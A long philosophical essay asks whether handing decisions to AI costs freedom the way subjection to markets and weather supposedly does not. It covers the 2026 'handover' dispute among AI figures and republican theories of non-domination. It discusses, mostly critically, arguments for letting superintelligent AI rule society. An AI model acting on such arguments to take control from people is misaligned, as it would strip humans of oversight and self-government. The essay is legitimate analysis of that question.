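# Is ceding decisions to AI different from being subject to markets and nature?

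## The argument that AI would only replace other forces beyond our control

According to the replacement argument, letting artificial intelligence (AI) govern society would not reduce anyone's freedom. People already live under forces that nobody controls, such as weather, disease and market prices, and AI would merely replace some of them. The argument matters because AI systems now make many decisions that people used to make themselves, and some of the people building these systems expect AI to direct society as a whole before long. Whether that would be a loss of freedom depends on what freedom is. On the old republican view, people are unfree when someone else has power over them that they do not control, even if that power never harms them. The answer then depends on whether an AI ruler is more like the weather or a master.

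Ceding a decision to AI means letting an AI system settle a matter without a human deciding it, whether or not humans can take the decision back. A handover goes much further, since what people cede in it is the general direction of society. The replacement argument covers everything from the smallest such decision to a full handover, which is part of its appeal and also a weakness. No single author seems to have made it from start to finish. Its parts turn up in essays, in a book about the modern state and in the remarks of people at AI companies. Assembled, they run as follows:

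1. Forces that nobody controls already govern much of human life.
2. Subjection to those forces is compatible with the freedom that people have.
3. Rule by AI would differ from subjection to those forces in no way that matters to freedom.
4. So ceding decisions to AI costs no freedom.

Few people would dispute the argument's first premise, that forces beyond our control already affect our lives. A farmer's year depends on the rain and on a grain price that thousands of strangers collectively set without meaning to. Philosophers call such forces impersonal because they limit people's options without any agent intending it. Dams and central banks weaken some of these forces but don't eliminate any.

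The claim that such forces are compatible with freedom can be read in two ways. Suppose a drought cuts the farmer's choice of crops from ten to two. On the first reading, the farmer has fewer options but is as free as before, because freedom concerns only relations between people. On the second, the drought takes away some freedom but leaves enough for a decent life. The argument works without further support only on the first reading. If impersonal forces reduce freedom, it matters how many there are, and a defender must also show that AI would replace an existing force rather than add another.

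AI could add to the forces beyond our control rather than replace them. If an AI system allocated a region's irrigation water during a drought, farmers would be subject to both the drought and the system. Much of what a handover to AI would displace is elections, courts and ministries, over which people have some control, however poor. The argument applies best where nobody controlled the decision to begin with, and poorly where AI would take over something that people used to vote on.

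The argument depends mostly on the premise that rule by AI is no different from being subject to markets and nature, which can mean two things. In the neutral version, AI is one uncontrolled force replacing another. Nobody will understand it or steer it, just as nobody steers the climate. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, and that the systems in control will be far beyond them. To the people living under those systems, that future would look like the neutral version. Harari offers it as a warning, and a proponent of the neutral version would have to reply that most people never understood finance anyway.

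The stronger version of the argument is that AI would be an improvement on forces such as drought, which happen regardless of the harm they do to a farmer, because a properly built AI would want the farmer to do well.

These two versions are in tension, because the neutral version relies on the similarity between AI and nature, while the stronger version relies on the difference. Suppose an AI system comes to operate the sluice gates upstream of a valley that floods every few years. Someone who favours the neutral version will say that the villagers had no say over the water before and have none now. Someone who favours the stronger version will say that the water is now controlled by something that cares whether the village floods. But an agent that acts on purpose, unlike a river, might come to have a different purpose and turn against the village. A careful defender can still consistently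 combine the two versions by claiming that the AI system makes people better off while leaving them exactly as free as the river did. That claim needs a separate argument that being subject to a purposeful agent is no worse for freedom than being subject to a river, and the comparison with nature does not supply one.

### Earlier forms

The closest precursor to the stronger version is "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. It describes competition that drives everyone to a result nobody wants, which Alexander names after the god to whom children were sacrificed. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the owners run one, each makes $700. If *k* owners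 switch their filters off, they each earn 1,000 − *k* dollars, while those who keep filtering earn 700 − *k*. An owner therefore gains $299 by switching off, whatever the others do, but if all of them switch off, they again earn nothing.

Alexander thinks much of history follows this pattern, from arms races to the spread of farming, and that technology is removing the limits that have kept it bearable. He thinks only something strong enough to stand outside every competition could end it, which the essay pictures as a gardener set over the whole world. He hopes for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that would optimise for human values. Based on what competition does to the things people value, he argues that blind forces already rule us and that a benevolent director would be better. He does not claim that people under the gardener would be as free as they were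 before.

Other writers have compared markets themselves with thinking machines. The classic description is in the economist Friedrich Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users all over the world economise on it, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage. No planner could gather all the facts that the price reflects. Some people go further and say that markets are already superintelligent. The statistician Cosma Shalizi came close to this in a 2010 essay, "The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone". The singularity is the moment when machines are supposed to surpass human understanding. Shalizi suggested that it had already happened in the industrial revolution, which created market systems and bureaucracies that process information on an inhuman scale. In *The Economist* in 2023, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry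 Farrell compared AI language models with markets, bureaucracies and even elections, as the kind of thing people have lived with for centuries. All this supports the premise that uncontrolled forces govern much of life, but it does little to support the premise that such forces are harmless to freedom. Shalizi, for one, stressed how coldly these systems treat the people inside them.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, used companies to test a different argument. "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022) examines the standard argument for expecting a catastrophe, which is that AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably differ from what is good for humans, and that systems with superhuman abilities will achieve their goals. Grace observes that the same reasoning could be applied to corporations, which also pursue a goal other than human welfare and can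 do things that no individual can. Yet few people infer that corporations make ruin nearly certain, so the reasoning may prove too much. Her point is about the likelihood of disaster rather than about freedom, since a world can escape catastrophe and still contain many unfree people. The parallel is also open to doubt, because a company consists of humans, who get tired, leak documents and sometimes refuse to do what they are told.

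The political theorist David Runciman made the longest comparison, in *The Handover* (2023). He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man, and argues that modern states and corporations are artificial decision-makers that outlive their members, run up debts that the unborn will pay, and have no conscience of their own. On his account, people handed much of their control to these bodies a few centuries ago and became far richer and safer for it, and AI is a second handover. But states and companies have needed human beings to do their thinking, and part of Runciman's worry is about what they will become once AI can do it for them.

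### From advice to rule

The conclusion that we lose no freedom by ceding decisions to AI groups together arrangements that have little in common. At one end, people use AI only for advice. A doctor asks an AI system what might explain a patient's symptoms, reads the answer and then makes the diagnosis. The doctor still decides and so has ceded nothing, but a doctor who always accepts the AI's answer is deciding in name only.

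When a task is delegated to a system, the system makes decisions within a job that someone else has set. The passenger of a self-driving car picks the destination and leaves the braking and steering to the car. The job has an end, and it is fairly clear what doing it badly would mean.

A city that lets an AI system set its water charges gives away more, because the authority is ongoing and covers people who never asked for it. The delegation is revocable if the council can withdraw that authority by a vote and still employs people who could do the work. If the council has dismissed everyone who understood the charges, it can hardly use its right to withdraw the authority.

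Under irrevocable rule, an AI would control a country's army, treasury and courts, with no procedure for removing it. The comparison with weather applies to this case, because nobody can dismiss the weather either. But the examples that make people comfortable with ceding decisions mostly involve arrangements that people can reverse. The example of a self-driving car, for instance, gives people no reason to accept a ruler they can't remove.

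### The dispute of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people who build AI and people who write about it quarrelled publicly over these distinctions. Alexander had started part of the quarrel in October with another essay, "Against Against Handover". As Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises it, Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to lump together. Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, is the view that humans should still put their own interests first, but may serve them best by placing aligned AIs, meaning ones whose aims fit with human interests, in positions of control.

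The same month, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he meant the industry's expectation that AI will become better than humans at running companies and governing bodies, and so will take them over. He said people in the industry agree on this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. Ball said he despised the consensus, and argued that if its adherents had been told five or ten years earlier what AI can do today, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about the speed of change, but it leaves open the eventual outcome, as Ball conceded. He said that if autonomous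 AI companies begin to beat human ones, liberals may have to give up many of their basic principles. A version of the lecture appeared on OpenAI's website in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were the author's own.

In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting the same resignation in a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI company. He said that permanent rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence exists, and that it was still better than everyone dying. Teslo remarks that he might have been stating a fact about the tides. She objects that after a handover people would be the well-kept inhabitants of a civilisation they no longer direct, and she cannot see what democracy would mean there or when most of humanity would have consented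 to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent enough. Of the arrangements Alexander describes, she thinks he favours one in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit, though she is not sure she has understood him.

The talk of tides makes this resignation easy to mistake for the replacement argument. But an unavoidable change can still take away people's freedom, as conquest often has. Calling a handover to AI inevitable therefore leaves open whether people would be free afterwards.

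The number of people who hold such views is uncertain. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that they make up 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the large companies, and a higher share of core staff inside them. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when the essay came out, so her estimate is best taken as an informed impression. It also counts people who hold different versions of the view. By Parekh's account, the people she met ranged from those who welcome a benevolent superintelligence to those who merely accept it to avoid something worse. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley similarly grouped different views together when he told his followers on 16 November that many in AI believe humanity should, or inevitably will, hand over control.

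On 25 November the news site Axios brought the dispute to a wider public. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) wrote that a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. She also cited past statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had said that society would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he had imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to humans. In an essay that year, he sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on a basis derived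 from human values. Mills also quotes him as saying that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

According to Mills, those who favour ceding such decisions argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing it control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical, just as it will make little sense for people to drive once self-driving cars are safer. This argument resembles the stronger version, but its proponents speak of results and don't mention freedom. The comparison with cars is also hard to extend to government. People agree on what a crash is, so they can count crashes, but much of politics is disagreement about what should count as a good result. Critics told Mills that the tendency to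 cede decisions was a slippery slope towards giving up free will. The term "free will" is slightly confusing here, since a person under a dictator loses political freedom but still has free will.

Amodei replied in writing the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro reports him as saying that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared the question with old arguments for autocracy, which might well decide faster but would still be wrong. His main complaint was that the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that carries out a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He favours a good deal of task automation, but he thinks it may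 have to slow or stop where it threatens severe disruption to jobs, or where AI helps build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is sound, and it gives reason to set aside most, though not all, of the remarks that Mills collected. An AI that handles a medical emergency does not govern anybody. But deciding who gets what in an entire economy is a large part of what governments do, and it is hard to describe as a task in the way driving is. However, Amodei had offered that economy as one possibility among others, and nothing in the quoted remarks calls for a ruler whom people could not remove. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders of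 Anthropic. This is still an inference, and Amodei has said the opposite on the record.

Rival executives argued for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that handing society over to AI was not acceptable, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea of doing so gradually "terrible". At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* discussed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Castro reports that Amodei responded by accusing unnamed competitors of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political positioning while they went on building the same products. Amodei and Altman hold similar views on the principle of human control.

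The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz also opposes handover, but thinks almost nobody on his side has said what should happen instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argues that "Handover is not the plan" is not a plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since AI will of course make some decisions, as his own coding assistant was doing while he wrote. But he thinks that if superintelligent AI exists, every alternative to handover he has seen either involves something worse or would soon fail. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that humans stay in control by monitoring AI closely and keeping well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones. Mowshowitz thinks well of the proposal but does not consider it a plan, because it depends on a cap on the speed of progress that Barak does not know how to set. The only course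 he considers neither a handover nor equally doomed is not building superintelligent AI.

Part of his reason is the pressure he expects. He quotes an OpenAI employee, writing under the name roon, who says that whatever organisations set out to do, they end up hastening powerful AI and handing more of themselves over to it, because that has been the surest route to success. Companies and governments are then in the same position as the fish farms on the lake. Each might prefer that all of them keep humans in charge, but each might gain by being the one that does not. A handover that came about this way would itself be the product of an impersonal force, and nobody would ever have decided whether to give the consent that Teslo asks about.

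Mowshowitz's challenge is serious for anyone who wants both superintelligence and human control, but it does not support the replacement argument. If every alternative to a handover were worse, people might have good reason to accept one, but they would still lose something, just as a besieged town loses something even when it has good reason to surrender.

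## Freedom as non-domination

If a town surrenders to mild conquerors, they may not stop the townspeople from doing anything they used to do. Most people would still say that the town has lost its freedom. Whether they are right depends on which of two definitions of freedom one accepts.

The dominant definition of freedom in twentieth-century English-speaking philosophy was non-interference, which means that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Its best-known statement is Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". An agent interferes with another person by removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of their options. For example, a guard removes an option by locking a door, a council replaces a free option with a costly one by fining people who use the door, and a clerk misrepresents an option by lying that the door is locked. The philosopher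 Philip Pettit, who uses this account of interference in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), also counts a credible threat to do any of these things. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, count only the removal of options, while others allow for interference that no agent carries out knowingly.

Republicans define freedom as non-domination. A person is dominated when another agent has a power to interfere with them that they do not control, whether or not the agent uses it. The usual example is a kind master who could legally whip his slaves on a whim but leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves have a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds two more awkward implications of that view: these slaves would be freer than a cruel master's slaves, and a slave would become freer as he got better at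 reading his master's moods and keeping on his good side. Republicans reply that he would be better off but no freer, since he would still need his master's permission for everything he did. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. An empire might neglect a colony and rarely interfere there, and the colony might then win independence and elect a government that passes many laws. Anyone who equates freedom with non-interference has to say that independence made the colonists less free. Joseph Priestley took the republican view in 1769 when he described the lightly governed American colonies as living in servitude, arguing that a power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

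Pettit has done more than anyone to turn this intuition into a theory. He and the criminologist John Braithwaite called the ideal "dominion" in 1990, and Pettit renamed it "antipower" in 1996 and non-domination in *Republicanism* (1997). Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes the definition from that book, on which one person has dominating power over another to the extent that they have "the capacity to interfere", on "an arbitrary basis", in certain choices the other can make. Having the capacity is enough, so a kind master still dominates. Domination can also be partial, since it requires power over only some of a person's choices. An employer who could sack people for their political opinions has power over what they say but perhaps none over where they live.

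Some power of this kind is too trivial to worry about. Pettit cares mainly about the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a decent life in a given society and that everyone can exercise at once, such as speaking, moving house and changing jobs. People have enough protection in those choices when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which Pettit calls the eyeball test. The test concerns the reasons people have, not how they feel, so a timid person may pass it and still be afraid, while a defiant slave fails it.

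### Where the idea came from

The historian Quentin Skinner argues that the idea of freedom as non-domination is much older than that of freedom as non-interference. *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998) traces it to Roman law, which divided people into the free and the enslaved, and defined a slave as someone in another person's power, however that person treated them. English opponents of Charles I took up the distinction in the 1640s. They objected to the king's right to veto laws, arguing that a people whose laws need one man's consent depend on him even if he rarely withholds it.

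Thomas Hobbes thought this was confused. He wrote in *Leviathan* that the city of Lucca had the word *libertas* on its towers, yet its citizens were no more exempt from serving the state than people in Constantinople. James Harrington answered in 1656 that even the highest official in Constantinople could lose his head whenever the sultan wished, whereas a citizen of Lucca could lose his only under the law. Hobbes had compared how much each state demanded of people, which left out Harrington's question of who could make those demands.

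Skinner argues in *Liberty as Independence* (2025) that the Hobbesian view prevailed only towards the end of the eighteenth century, when opponents of the American and French revolutions needed a reply to people who called themselves slaves because they had no vote. The historian Rachel Hammersley suggests a further cause in a post with the same title. Radicals of the 1780s wanted ordinary citizens to have weapons and military training as well as votes, and she thinks alarm at this prospect may have helped to discredit their idea of liberty.

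This history suggests that philosophers didn't invent the older definition to win an argument about kindly masters, though it doesn't show that the definition is correct. It is also embarrassing for republicans, because many of the writers who hated dependence for themselves accepted it for wives, servants and actual slaves. Modern republicans have had to extend to everybody a status that much of the tradition kept for a few men.

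### When power is arbitrary

Power can be arbitrary without being random, since a slave who can predict his master is still a slave. But not all discretion is arbitrary. Most republicans don't think a central bank's discretion over interest rates makes anyone unfree, provided the bank is accountable for the goals it pursues.

Pettit's 1997 test for domination was whether anything forces the holder of power to track the interests of the people subject to it. But somebody has to decide what those interests are. If a government locks people up and is right that this serves their interests, the test seems to imply that it has not dominated them. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) argue in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* that a test of this kind makes freedom moralised, meaning that nobody can tell whether people are free without first settling moral questions about how others ought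 to treat them.

By 2012, in *On the People's Terms*, Pettit was using control as the test for domination. Another person's power over me does not dominate me if I control it, which requires that I can influence it and use that influence to direct it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with twenty-four hours' notice. When she begs for the key sooner and he refuses, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) shows how strict this test is. Bob does dominate Andrea if he keeps the key because she annoys him, or even because he worries about her health.

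Philosophers disagree about how much changed between the two books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "uncontrolled" as a clearer word for the same idea. Carter and Shnayderman see the change as an attempt to escape the charge of moralising. They think it fails because no citizen controls the state the way Andrea controls Bob. Citizens have at most an equal share in controlling it, and requiring equal shares is itself a moral demand.

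An equal share of control among fifty million people is also very small. Pettit answers with his "tough-luck test". Suppose a government builds a prison next to someone's house. If citizens share equally in an adequate system of control, with elections, courts and chances to contest decisions, the householder has good reason to attribute the result to bad luck rather than a hostile will. The decision can pass the test even if an official bore a grudge, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without it. This plausibly explains why losing a fair vote differs from taking orders. But "control" means something different here than it did in Andrea's case, since the householder controls nothing about the prison.

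The political theorist Frank Lovett prefers a procedural test, on which power is arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett made arbitrariness one of three conditions for domination, along with dependence on a relationship and an imbalance of power within it. Dependence is greater the more a person would lose by leaving. A migrant whose visa is tied to the job depends more on a bullying manager than a shop assistant with savings and other job offers does.

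Both of these extra conditions are open to doubt. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, questions whether an imbalance of power is needed. Two neighbours who could each burn down the other's house and get away with it are equals, yet each seems to live at the other's mercy. As for dependence, Pettit thinks that an armed mugger who meets someone alone in a park dominates them for as long as the encounter lasts, although the two had no relationship to leave. Gädeke uses the mugger to argue that the idea of a mere capacity to interfere is ambiguous, because it either covers far too much or reduces to a concern with interference.

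The tests give different results for a board that controls all the water in a valley. If a court compels the board to serve the farmers' interests, it passes the 1997 test. If it strictly follows published rules that it cannot change, it passes Lovett's. But if the farmers have no share in choosing the board or its rules, it fails the 2012 test in both cases. Lovett's test allows the board to regulate all use of water without dominating anyone, though few people would want to live under such a board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers from a similar case that non-interference must have some value of its own, whatever else freedom involves. The difference between the tests matters for AI because a machine might follow its rules more consistently than any official, even though the people living under it could not change them.

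### A storm and a master

The two definitions can rank the same pair of people in opposite orders. Suppose that A and B each have four options. A storm has a 20% chance of closing one of A's. B has a master who could close any of the four but is so easy-going that there is only a 1% chance of his closing one. The expected number of options, which is the average over many repetitions of the same situation, is then:

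- for A, 4 − 0.20 × 1 = 3.8
- for B, 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.99

So B can expect to have more options than A. But most philosophers who define freedom as non-interference would not count the storm as interference, because nobody caused it, and if it isn't counted, A ranks above B.

| Measure | A (storm) | B (master) | Who is freer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected options, counting every obstacle | 3.8 | 3.99 | B |
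| Expected options, counting only human-made obstacles | 4 | 3.99 | A |
| Non-domination | no master | a master over all four options | A |

The second and third rows agree about A, but for different reasons. On the count of human-made obstacles, A is ahead by a hundredth of an option, and if the master became so gentle that he would never close any option, A and B would be level. For a republican, the gap would not change, because the master would still have the same power over the four options even if he had no interest in using it.

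For the replacement argument, this means that the choice of measure settles much of the dispute in advance. Someone who counts every obstacle can say that exchanging a storm for a master is a gain in freedom of 0.19 of an option, which is more than the argument needs. Someone who counts only what people do to each other has to call it a loss, though a tiny one. On the republican view, the exchange turns a free person into a dependent one. (Whether storms and markets belong in the count at all is a separate dispute.)

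The 1% figure may also be low because B knows which option the master dislikes and avoids it. If B tried that option, the master might close it six times in ten. Carter's and Kramer's measures take this into account, because they include how likely interference would be if the person attempted each action. Three safe options and one with a 40% chance of staying open give B an expected total of 3.4, well below A's 3.8. A careful count of options therefore reflects much of what republicans object to in the life of a slave who survives by pleasing his master. It doesn't reflect their objection to a master who would leave all four options open whatever B did.

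In *Freedom as independence* (2016), Christian List and Laura Valentini propose a position between the two sides. They ask whether freedom requires constraints to be absent only as things stand or robustly, meaning across a range of nearby possible situations as well. They also ask whether every constraint counts, or only those that fail some moral test. Liberals such as Berlin require only actual absence and count every constraint. Republicans require robust absence but, on List and Valentini's reading, count only arbitrary constraints. List and Valentini require robust absence and count every constraint, justified or not. If a fair and properly controlled state imprisons a burglar, it has not dominated him by Pettit's definition, which commits Pettit to the odd-sounding claim that imprisonment need not take away freedom. List and Valentini can say that the burglar is unfree and that this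 may well be justified.

That is an advantage, but it has a serious drawback. Carter and Shnayderman imagine Mark, whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. She has no wish to do so, just as the kindly master has no wish to use his whip. If the mere possibility of interference makes the slave unfree, it also makes Mark unfree, along with everyone who crosses a road or eats in a restaurant. Republicans can answer that Mark's wife would go to prison, so she could not interfere with impunity. List and Valentini cannot give that answer because they count all constraints alike.

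### Whether only the probability matters

Carter and Kramer object that republicanism adds nothing true to a well-made theory of non-interference. William Paley similarly suggested in 1785 that people who talk about independence really mean security against interference. Carter and Kramer accept that a slave with a kind master is badly off and explain why in terms of probability. The master may lose his temper, sell the slave, or die and leave him to a brutal heir. Over a lifetime these chances add up, so the slave is less free than someone with no master.

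This view would class a slave as virtually free only if his master were extremely unlikely ever to sell him, to interfere with him whatever he did, or to die without having arranged for his release. Carter and Shnayderman call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". Liberals say that if it did occur, the slave would have nothing to fear, and it would be strange to insist that he was unfree. Kramer makes the point with a gentle giant who could crush everyone nearby but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer does not think the giant's overwhelming power makes his neighbours less free.

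Republicans reply that one can lower the chance of interference by improving the master's character, as medieval books of advice to princes tried to do, or by reducing his power over others, but that only the second makes anyone free. According to Pettit, people have reason to worry about any bad treatment in proportion to its probability, whether or not anyone yet has the power to inflict it. But someone already in another's power has a further complaint, however unlikely the bad treatment becomes.

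The main question seems to me to be whether that further complaint is about freedom, and I doubt that more examples will settle it. Simpson notices how much depends on word order. "She will not interfere, but she could" sounds like a description of unfreedom, while "She could interfere, but she will not" sounds like reassurance. In practice the two camps often want the same laws. Kramer himself says that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. The camps disagree about cases where somebody has great power and is very reliably kind. Such cases are rare enough among human beings to ignore, but some people hope to build a ruler like that with AI.

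Some republicans now give probability a larger role. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) holds that people are unfree when they are subject to a risk of arbitrary interference. She applies this to members of minorities who fear rogue police officers, and argues that what they are warranted in believing about the risk sometimes affects whether they are free.

### Whether any group could dominate anyone

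Another objection is that nobody could ever be free in the republican sense. Any one person is weaker than a few others acting together, so if the mere capacity to interfere is domination, everyone is always dominated by the groups that could form against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the coalition problem, a term it takes from the political scientist Keith Dowding.

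Simpson develops it with a slave who has three masters. Any two of them could overpower him, but none could do so alone. In one version, the first master wants to attack and is looking for a partner, but the other two refuse. The slave is plainly at their mercy, since either could change her mind. In another version, all three are kind. The versions differ only in what the first master wants, and republicans already hold that a master's good intentions don't make a slave free. So the three kind masters dominate him too.

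Simpson then turns from slavery to caste. A Dalit, a man from the castes once called untouchable, draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. They might once have joined together to lynch him for it, but every villager has since come to reject the caste system, and he now uses the well without worry. Most people would say he has been liberated. By Pettit's own standard, though, he is still not free, because the villagers could attack him if they chose and only their convictions stop them.

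Republicans can't simply deny that loose collections of people have powers, because their own theory relies on one such collection, the people. The state protects citizens from each other, and the people's ability to resist it, by voting, protesting and, as a last resort, rebelling, prevents it from becoming their master. If a population has this collective power before it organises, Simpson argues, then the masters and the villagers have collective power too. If it does not, the state dominates everyone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a related argument in *The Pecking Order* (2023).

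Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept most of the steps but deny that people already have the power to act together merely because they might do so. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of the people living nearby could overpower her. But even if two of them wanted to, they could not do it together unless each knew that the other wanted to, knew that the other knew this, and had a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, each would take a serious risk by sounding the other out. Until they meet those conditions, they might come to dominate the jogger, but they don't dominate her yet.

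By contrast, every white customer in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century knew that if one of them told a Black visitor to leave, the others would back him up. They dominated the visitor even before anyone spoke. Lovett later called a group in this position a latent team.

Pettit uses the same distinction to explain how the people can check the state without becoming a tyrant. In his more recent terms, they are a team with a limited stock of ready-made plans for voting, suing and protesting, but none for persecuting a chosen individual. Drivers who follow the rules of the road manage together to avoid collisions, but this gives them no joint power to hunt down cyclists. Kolodny objects that the people could harm someone by ceasing to hold the state back. Pettit answers that having a plan for checking the state does not give people a plan for jointly stopping.

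I find this convincing about the jogger and less so about the masters. The jogger is protected because her neighbours don't know what the others want, but a group chat could quickly change that. Kolodny has complained that such ignorance is hardly an external check. Pettit's reply, that the ignorance still means the power does not exist, is correct but not very reassuring. Three masters could reach an understanding so easily that Lovett and Pettit concede the slave may have good reason to fear them. They attribute this to the probability that the masters will acquire the power to interfere. This is consistent with their longstanding view that non-domination should itself be as probable as possible, but it means the theory relies partly on probability where it was supposed to rely on power alone. Moen's (2023) cautious verdict in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* seems about right. Republican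 freedom may be possible, but its demand for protection is too vague to be sure, whereas List and Valentini's freedom as independence is impossible.

### What survives if the theory is wrong

Kolodny also has a different explanation of what is wrong with having a master. He thinks the slave's complaint is about inferiority, and that republicans have mistaken it for one about exposure to another's will. On his view, people have a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and slavery and caste are the extreme violations of that claim. Pettit tests this view on Nora and Torvald, the couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over his wife. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, if Torvald refused to use that power and sincerely regretted having it, he would no longer be her superior in the objectionable sense. Yet it would still be up to him whether Nora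 could do as she liked, and she would surely still want the law changed.

Critics of non-domination need much of the same information as its defenders. Carter and Kramer have to know how probable interference is, including when people do what the powerful dislike and after power changes hands. Estimating that requires knowing who could interfere and what would stop them. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, keeps the liberal way of measuring freedom but argues that freedom under a master is worth less, even when there is plenty of it. If so, people living under a powerful agent may have lost something even if they still have many options.

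Since no institution can remove every power to interfere, Simpson thinks that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue, their willingness to hold back when they could get away with harm. Someone who agrees will care more than a republican does about the character of whoever holds power, and will need evidence that that person's restraint is real and will last.

The disagreement with Kolodny makes the largest practical difference. Kolodny holds that only a natural person can be someone's superior. He thinks it is a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body such as a state, although he accepts that people can be inferior to the officials who act in its name. If the same is true of machines, nobody could be inferior to an AI system, and any complaint of inferiority would have to be against the people who own or direct it.

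## Whether nature and markets dominate anyone

Nobody owns or directs a drought, so a farmer who loses a crop to one has no master to blame. Most republicans conclude that nature dominates nobody, and many say the same about markets. The replacement argument similarly assumes that people can be subject to many uncontrolled forces and still be free. That assumption is fairly safe for droughts but less so for markets, because people write the rules of a market and other people give orders within it.

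### Dependence on things and on people

The classic statement is in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile, or Education* (1762), a treatise about the upbringing of an imaginary boy. Rousseau distinguishes dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on people, which comes from society. He thinks dependence on things does not harm freedom, whereas dependence on people corrupts masters and slaves alike. The boy's tutor should therefore let him learn from things. If the boy breaks his bedroom window, the tutor lets him sleep in the draught instead of scolding him.

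Rousseau hoped that politics could work in the same way. He wrote that if no human power could ever break a country's laws, dependence on people would turn back into dependence on things. That comes close to the idea that a perfectly consistent machine would leave people as free as the weather does. But in *The Social Contract*, published the same year, laws leave people free only if the citizens make them together. The boy's upbringing is also odd, because he still depends on a person, who controls him through things. Rousseau tells the tutor to arrange the boy's surroundings and let him believe that he is in charge, and remarks that no subjection is as complete as one that keeps up the appearance of freedom.

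Berlin borrowed Rousseau's remark that "the nature of things does not madden us, only ill will does" to separate being unable to do something from being unfree to do it. People who can't jump ten feet into the air lack an ability, but they aren't unfree. Berlin thought that whether a man too poor to buy bread is also unfree depends partly on economics, because it depends on a theory about why he is poor. The man is unfree if other people's arrangements keep him poor, even if those people never meant to. So Berlin did not treat the market's unintended effects as natural events like the weather, though many people read him as a friend of the market.

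Pettit (2012) draws the same distinction by saying that an obstacle *vitiates* a choice if it reduces what a person can do, and that other people *invade* the choice if they control it. A drought that makes it impossible to grow rice vitiates a farmer's choice of crops, while a landlord who can forbid rice invades it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) explains that the farmer without water is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice, because the question of who controls it arises only once the farmer can make it. He still wants the state to address poverty and illness, because they deprive people of choices and leave them at the mercy of anyone who can offer them money or care.

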